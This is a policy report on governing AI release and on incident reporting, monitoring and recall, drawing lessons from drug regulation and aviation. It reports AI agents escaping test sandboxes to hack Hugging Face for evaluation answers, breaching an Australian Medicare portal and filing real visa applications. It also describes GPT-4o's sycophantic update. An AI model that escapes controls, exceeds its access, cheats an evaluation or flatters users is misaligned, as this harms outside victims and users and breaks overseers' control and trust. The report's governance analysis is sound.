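Staged release that begins with the first customer starts too late for some AI models, because they can harm outsiders while still in internal testing. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and CyberScoop reports that some of them hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

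Drug regulators avoid this gap by treating the first human trial as a stage that needs permission. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a company runs a powerful new model with access to tools or the internet, even for a test. Amodei's proposed mandatory risk assessments for internal training runs move in this direction, as does Anthropic's delay of full internal use. But testers often learn how dangerous a model is only by running it, so the first stage has to rely on physical and technical limits on what the model can reach rather than on earlier evidence about how it behaves.

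### Weights that nobody can call back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can return to an earlier stage by cutting off access. Makers of open-weight models give up that option by publishing the weights, which lets users copy the model without limit and train away its refusals. In the worked example, publishing the weights would mean going straight to the last stage, with no way to scale back the release if harm were discovered later.

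A company that plans to publish a model's weights can still run the earlier stages on its own computers first. This would catch many ordinary failures, but an attacker with the weights can alter the model in ways that customers could not during those stages, so testers would also have to try altering it. Stolen weights have the same effect as weights published without any stages, which is one reason Anthropic said its six-week delay was partly to improve security.

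### Groups that differ from later users

The calculation for the 1-in-50,000 harm depends on every group being a fair sample of later users. Suppose the product harms only people with a certain vulnerability, who make up 2% of the population, and injures 1 in 1,000 of them. The overall rate is still 1 in 50,000. But if the 100,000 people in the second stage include nobody with the vulnerability, the chance of seeing an injury is zero instead of 86%.

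This is a realistic worry for AI. The partners who receive a model first are often large companies with security staff, and they use it for work. Lonely teenagers, people in a mental health crisis and most attackers get access later. Drug trials have a similar weakness, since many exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

Testers who suspect which people are vulnerable can recruit them on purpose. In the example, testing 1,000 volunteers with the vulnerability would injure one person on average and give a 63% chance of seeing at least one injury. This is far more efficient than testing 100,000 people at random, but it deliberately puts the most fragile people at risk, so it is acceptable only with their consent and close supervision. Testers must also guess who is vulnerable, and they may have nothing to base the guess on when the kind of harm is unknown.

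Some failures appear only when many people use a product at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the power cut, so many requests arrived together that the workers fell behind and stationary taxis blocked junctions, a problem that a trial with twenty cars would not have revealed.

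## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Even a careful staged release will miss some harms that later appear in ordinary use. Nobody is running an experiment at that stage, so someone has to notice the injury, suspect the product and report the case to an authority that can compare it with others. Drug regulators have relied on doctors and patients for these reports since the thalidomide disaster, so there is good evidence on how often this works.

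### Side effects found after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (about a third) had a safety problem that led to official action after approval. There were 123 such actions: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), and 59 other safety announcements. For each affected drug, the first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Problems were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval and among those the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline for a decision.

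These figures omit harms that nobody has yet connected to a drug, and they include some warnings about dangers that doctors already suspected. Still, companies withdrew only 3 of the 222 drugs, which suggests that doctors could usually manage newly discovered dangers.

Finding out about incidents is the harder part. An American drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and "unexpected", meaning that the label doesn't mention it. But the company can report only what it hears about, and doctors and patients generally have no duty to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by more thorough methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. Many of those were mild, but among studies of particular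 serious reactions the median was still 85%.

### Waiting for three reports

Suppose the product that seriously injures someone once in every 50,000 uses is now on general sale, and an authority opens an inquiry when it has three reports. If people report 6% of injuries, the median rate in the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the third report comes after an average of 50 injuries and 2.5 million uses. If people report 60%, it comes after 5 injuries and 250,000 uses. The higher reporting rate means the inquiry opens after 45 fewer injuries, even though nobody knows any more about the product in advance.

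Delays in sending reports also lead to more injuries, and how many depends on how heavily people use the product. At 10,000 uses a day, an inquiry starts after 250 days at the low reporting rate and after 25 days at the high rate, while a 15-day delay in sending the last report adds only 3 injuries. At 100 million uses a day, enough injuries for three reports occur within 36 minutes even at the low rate, but a 15-day delay adds 30,000 more. For a popular AI model, the deadline for sending reports can therefore matter far more than the reporting rate.

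The reports also have to reach the same place. If people send them at random to three agencies that don't share information, it takes about five reports on average before any one agency has three. At the low rate, that means about 4.2 million uses instead of 2.5 million.

### Searching health records

The example assumes that each injury is unusual enough for someone to suspect the product. The arthritis painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among the older people who took it, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 patients in 2000 found roughly four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen had protected patients' hearts. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a second trial found about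 twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx as with a placebo.

Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates to the whole country. Their more useful finding was that, among 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian insurer and hospital group, those who took Vioxx had a higher risk, especially at high doses. The patient records they used ended in 2001, so someone searching them in 2002 could probably have found the danger two years before Merck withdrew the drug.

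In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for searching patients' records for signs of harm from drugs already on sale, and the full version, called Sentinel, started in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep the records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, the heart attacks among people who started one drug and among similar people who started another. The insurers and hospital groups run it and return mainly totals, so they don't share most patients' details.

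A search can also correct a false alarm. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received a surge of reports of serious bleeding. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth et al., 2013) describes a search with Sentinel's pilot version that found less bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably reported more cases because the drug was new. But this search did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older patients made that adjustment and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines.

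An AI regulator could use a similar arrangement, in which developers keep their conversation records and run searches that the regulator sends them. OpenAI has already searched its own records for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance. However, a health record can contain both a prescription and a later heart attack, while an AI company usually has only the conversation. Searches would therefore find misbehavior more easily than injuries, and they would miss models that people run on their own computers. Authorities will have to rely on reports to learn about many harms from AI.

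### What AI developers must report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed their own, and in October 2026 the White House announced a federal one. The table compares the main EU and US rules with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products.

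| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
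| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | The state |
| White House task force (October 2026) | Incidents involving the company's models | Immediately | Federal officials |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

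The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models "without undue delay". The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that a separate article covers incident reporting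 for high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are the theft or alteration of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, and both count only if someone dies or is physically hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, which counts only under certain conditions that became very important in 2026. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

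The reports also differ in content. California's include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Reports under the European code include the chain of events, the people harmed, the company's response and eventually an analysis of the cause, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. Only the European report would contain much that could help another developer avoid the same failure.

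As of mid-September 2026, US federal law imposed no general duty to report dangerous AI behavior, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These duties may not apply when a model behaves alarmingly in a test.

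The White House acted the following month, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to complete a practice form but used the real one when the practice form wouldn't load. The department processed none of the applications. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Days later, the task force asked a senior defense official to design the reporting process.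 Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

A company can't easily report an incident "immediately" when it doesn't yet know what happened. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this by requiring only an early warning within 24 hours. The manufacturer can leave most of the facts for the 72-hour notice and the analysis for the final report. SB 53 gives a company 15 days and requires only a short statement, so California may get a report that is neither fast nor detailed.

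### The intrusion at Hugging Face

These rules had their first major test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the evaluation, apparently without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

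Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Nobody had died or been hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the answer is less clear and go through the conditions for that kind. The model must have deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The agents certainly bypassed restrictions, but the public evidence did not show whether they tried to hide it. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, which was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This condition is the hardest to meet, because the break-in did limited financial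 damage and was far from causing 50 deaths.

An official would have to investigate to find out whether all these conditions were met, but the report is supposed to start the investigation. Reporting also shouldn't depend on legislators' foresight, yet California's law lists the kinds of incidents its legislators could imagine, and the first major incident didn't clearly fit any of them. New York and Illinois will get reports sooner than California does, but their laws use the same list of incidents.

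American drug law avoids this with the word "unexpected", which covers whatever the label leaves out. Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for AI. Companies would report what is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, including surprising behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the list, because an event that is surprising one year may be routine the next. A vague trigger makes it easier for a company to claim that it saw nothing unusual, but it would struggle to call its agents' break-in at another company expected.

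In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and Fischer and Presta note that the Commission guidance that includes them is not binding. However, the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would make little sense if they didn't count as serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another incident, known as RubyGems, for which the duty to report already looks doubtful. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

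The European rules at least gave the AI Office the power to request more information. The office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Some legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases.

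The incident changed some positions in California. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

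### Late notice in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. So for about two of the three months, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the last month but none of the first two, because such deadlines start when the company finds out. To shorten those first two months, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better.

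OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning is meant to prevent this kind of delay. Until the owner of a system knows about a breach, they can't repair the weakness or check what else has come through it. But the AI rules in Europe and California have companies report to those governments' own authorities, so it isn't clear that either would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A duty to warn the victim directly would fill this gap, and no one would have to judge whether the incident was catastrophic.

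Google was no faster to disclose a similar case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, makes seven recommendations. Most address gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed.

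GovAI proposes requiring companies to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second requirement is essential because OpenAI's agents caused damage before one of the models involved was publicly available. SB 53 already covers some internal incidents, but its high threshold excludes most of them.

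GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward. A less candid company might have stayed silent. Preserving data matters because the information that explains an incident is easily overwritten before anyone realizes its importance, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* observes. The European code requires companies to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but that helps little if nobody kept the records from the weeks before the incident.

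GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, and GovAI says such voluntary inquiries have produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Arnold and Llerena list several of these questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. The answers determine whether the main lesson is about the models or about one badly secured test, and a company that chooses what investigators may examine can steer them toward the answer it prefers.

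The remaining recommendations are to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which shield companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan repairs. Officials would share the lessons across the industry and check that developers make the repairs. Reports do little good if an agency only files them, so it needs at least enough expert staff to read them. How it should act on a confirmed report is a separate problem.

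GovAI wrote its recommendations after the known cases, so they fit those cases well but may fit future incidents less well. An article in Tech Policy Press criticizes the EU's draft guidance for assuming that each incident is caused by one system, when some serious risks come from many systems interacting or from small effects that accumulate. No single company would see all of such an incident. An authority might, but only if it also collected reports of events that looked minor on their own.

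### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines.

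The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. It soon realized that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, pilots have instead sent their reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details. They then remove identifying details and add some of the reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes any penalty for it, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

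Near misses are useful to report because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the product that injures someone once in 50,000 uses also causes 100 near misses per injury, or one in every 500 uses. Even if people report only 6% of near misses, the authority will receive three reports after about 25,000 uses. By then the product will have caused 0.5 injuries on average, compared with 50 if the authority waits for three injury reports. Raising the reporting rate for injuries to 60% would only reduce that number to five. Reporting near misses works only if people can recognize them and if they have the same causes as injuries.

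Aviation's incident reporting model would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly for many airlines, so removing a few details hides who made a report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of a new kind of behavior might reveal which one was responsible. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in preventing crashes, while employees of AI companies may be less directly exposed to the danger and more worried about losing their jobs. SB 53 protects employees who report that their company is breaking the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but those who report an ordinary near miss can't count on that protection.

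Voluntary reports are useful for discovering new kinds of harm, but they can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. A country can combine them with mandatory reports of serious incidents, as aviation does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses what each type of reporting is useful for and treats anonymity, enforcement and the level of harm as separate choices.

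### Too many reports

A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm an agency. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehavior. At that rate, a company whose agents performed a million such tasks a day would see about 630 flags a day, or nearly 230,000 a year. Most would repeat the same few problems, and an official reading thousands of them might miss a new one.

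The FDA receives about two million reports about drugs a year and uses statistics to decide which to examine first. If 3% of the reports about one drug mention a particular eye disease, compared with 0.1% of the reports about all other drugs, that ratio of 30 is a reason to investigate. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug, and it partly corrects for under-reporting if people underreport all reactions to a similar degree. But news coverage of a side effect prompts more reports of it, which raises the ratio even if the danger hasn't changed.

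AI companies could report common near misses as periodic totals, with a few examples of each type, and report individually only severe or new events. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic and aggregated reports partly because they cost companies less. But the company would then decide how to group events and could hide a new problem in an old category, so the agency would need the right to inspect a sample of the underlying records.

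### The incentive to stay silent

A company that reports an incident gives evidence to regulators and to anyone who might sue it. Suppose a report would lead to $50 million in damages and lost business. If the company stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out, in which case it would lose the same $50 million and pay a fine for failing to report. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost of silence is $5.1 million. The fine would have to exceed $450 million to make reporting cheaper.

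According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum EU fine for failing to report a serious incident is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. But a regulator would rarely impose the maximum, and no fine will make a company report an incident that it is confident does not count as serious.

Increasing the chance of discovery also helps, but with a $1 million fine, that chance would have to reach 98% before a company saved money by reporting. The other possibility is to reduce what a company loses by reporting. The EU says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests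 that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary system and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

A safe harbor could easily protect companies too much. In the example, reporting becomes the cheaper choice only if its cost falls from $50 million to below $5.1 million. If most of that $50 million is compensation, victims would lose most of what they are owed. Aviation's safe harbor covers only penalties for unintentional violations and excludes accidents, so injured passengers can still sue. The same limits seem right for AI. They would encourage companies to report near misses, which have no victims, but would do much less to encourage reports of serious harm.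 To learn about serious harm, authorities would still need large fines and other sources of information, such as protected employees, outside evaluators and victims who can identify the agent that attacked them.

### Trade secrets

Incident reports can contain details that competitors or attackers could use. California exempts the reports from its public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. Secrecy is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that hasn't been fixed. But it kept other airlines from learning about United's near miss in 1974, and AI developers that don't hear about one another's failures may repeat them.

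Other developers usually don't need the secret part of an incident report. For example, they could learn that agents had escaped a test environment because of a certain type of design mistake, without seeing the model's weights or the company's code. An agency could publish such a summary once the company had fixed the weakness. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports in confidence with the federal government, which has more of the expertise needed to judge threats to national security. They criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use.

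SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish only an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The first is due January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by the end of November had clearly met the law's definition of an incident, so the first summary may leave out the breakouts that prompted the demand for better reporting.

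## Restricting, correcting or withdrawing a system in use

Reports of harm protect people only if someone acts on them. Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks. Authorities can respond to a dangerous product in several ways, and they usually want more evidence before taking more drastic measures.

### From warnings to recalls

The mildest measure is a warning, which leaves the decision to users. A restriction limits who may use the product or for what. A forced update requires the company to change the product. A suspension stops its use until the company has dealt with the danger. A recall takes it out of use altogether, although American regulators also use the word for repairs, including software updates. The table gives an American example of each.

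| Measure | Example | What the authority must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | New warning on a drug label | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, but not proof |
| Restriction | Limits on who may prescribe or receive a drug | The benefits will outweigh the risks only with the restriction |
| Forced update | FAA order to modify an aircraft | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design |
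| Suspension | Immediate suspension of a drug's approval | An imminent hazard to public health |
| Recall | FDA order to recall a medical device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |

An authority can meet any of these tests without having foreseen the harm, and it may not even need to understand the cause. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without identifying an engineering mistake. This precedent is helpful for AI because people can often count a model's failures long before they can explain them.

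The bigger difficulty is that although a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, the FDA generally has to justify removing it once it is on sale. In 2011 the agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. In 2019, a large trial found that it didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, the manufacturer asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. Suspending a drug's approval avoids this delay because the hearing comes afterwards, but the government has apparently used this emergency power only once, in 1977.

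The EU AI Act contains most of the same measures. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate", and the article sets no further test for this. In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

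### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on that one sensor, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

About a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The directive was in effect an interim measure. The FAA already understood the basic problem and had decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes.

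In December, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years. The FAA let the planes keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then.

The forecast implies a low short-term risk, even though the total sounds alarming. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft for 30 years) is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. The fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft at the time, so the chance of another crash before July was only 2% or 3%. This may be partly why waiting seemed acceptable, although the committee could not find out which senior officials had seen the analysis.

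These figures assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS malfunctioned. If the true figure was 1 in 10, the chance of a crash before July was nearly one in four. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, when FAA guidance expects four, and had judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this. But the FAA could have checked its forecast against the crash that had just happened. At one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years, the fleet of about 240 aircraft would have one crash in about 40 years, but this one came after the MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months.

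FAA staff also spent time examining whether Boeing had broken any rules. A draft review in February 2019 concluded that it had not, but following the rules did not guarantee that the aircraft was safe. That month, FAA officials described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Within two days, China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA saw no basis for grounding it. According to an inspector general's report quoted by AVweb, the agency's first flight data lacked enough detail to compare the crash with the Lion Air crash, and early information about the plane's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be responsible. Some FAA engineers in Seattle wanted to ground the fleet anyway. NBC San Diego reports that one of them estimated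 the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official said this meant a 25% chance within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the estimate because the engineer had no detailed flight data to support it.

On the afternoon of March 13, the FAA reversed its position and grounded the fleet, the last major aviation regulator to do so. Boeing had shown officials that the two planes had moved in similar ways, and that investigators had found a part from the second plane's wing flaps in the retracted position. MCAS operates only when the flaps are retracted.

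The FAA's delay after the Lion Air crash was probably a worse mistake than the later three-day wait that critics have concentrated on. A 25% chance of a crash in 60 days is about 0.5% a day, so waiting three days carried a risk of about 1.4%. That is high for an airliner, but the wait gave the FAA evidence that settled the question. In the months after the Lion Air crash, the FAA already knew what was wrong and was waiting for a repair, while Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same fault.

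The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday. The FAA has also acted faster since, grounding the 737-9 MAX within hours of a panel blowing out of one over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. It then let each of the 171 aircraft return to service after passing an inspection. That case was easier because an inspector can check whether a panel is secure but not whether a pilot will react within four seconds.

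### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

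According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favorable results, and it decided to release the update.

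OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it. The user trial recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so it was partly training the model to do well in the trial. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

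OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own computers, still had the old version, and didn't have to prove to anyone that withdrawing the update was justified. The harm was also easy to notice, because users could recognize flattery in a single conversation. If the update had slowly made people dependent on the chatbot, two days of monitoring would have shown very little. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

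### Updates approved in advance

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and no regulator had to approve them. By contrast, American makers of medical software generally need the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every round of retraining requires a new application, a company may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

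The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews together with the original product. If the agency authorizes the plan, the company can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. Suppose a program checks photographs of moles for skin cancer but works with only one type of camera. The "description of modifications" would state that the company intends to add other cameras. The "modification protocol" would specify which photographs the company will collect, how it will retrain the program, how accurate the new version must be and how users will receive it. The "impact assessment" would weigh the benefits and risks, such as a possible loss of accuracy for the original camera.

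This is a good way to regulate a product that keeps changing, because the company has to predict only its own changes, not all their effects. The company also commits to a passing score before it knows the result. But a plan's value depends on its tests. If OpenAI had needed a plan for GPT-4o and had listed the tests it was already running, the sycophantic update would probably have passed. A plan may also be little use for repairing an unforeseen fault, since the company could not have described the repair in advance. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the August 2025 version of the guidance sets out when a change still requires a new application.

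### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that only 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, and 109 of the 182 recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for devices in general cleared by the same route. That route does not require companies to test a device on patients beforehand.

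Clinical testing seems to reduce recalls, though it is unclear by how much. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. Lee and colleagues likewise found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for some other differences. But Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalled devices in their study, and the evidence for an effect became weak when they adjusted for a longer list of differences.

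Some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software sold on its own. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer had not expected. The figures also leave out unnoticed faults.

A recall can remain unfinished for years after it starts. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the recalls were still open when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

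### Products that people depend on

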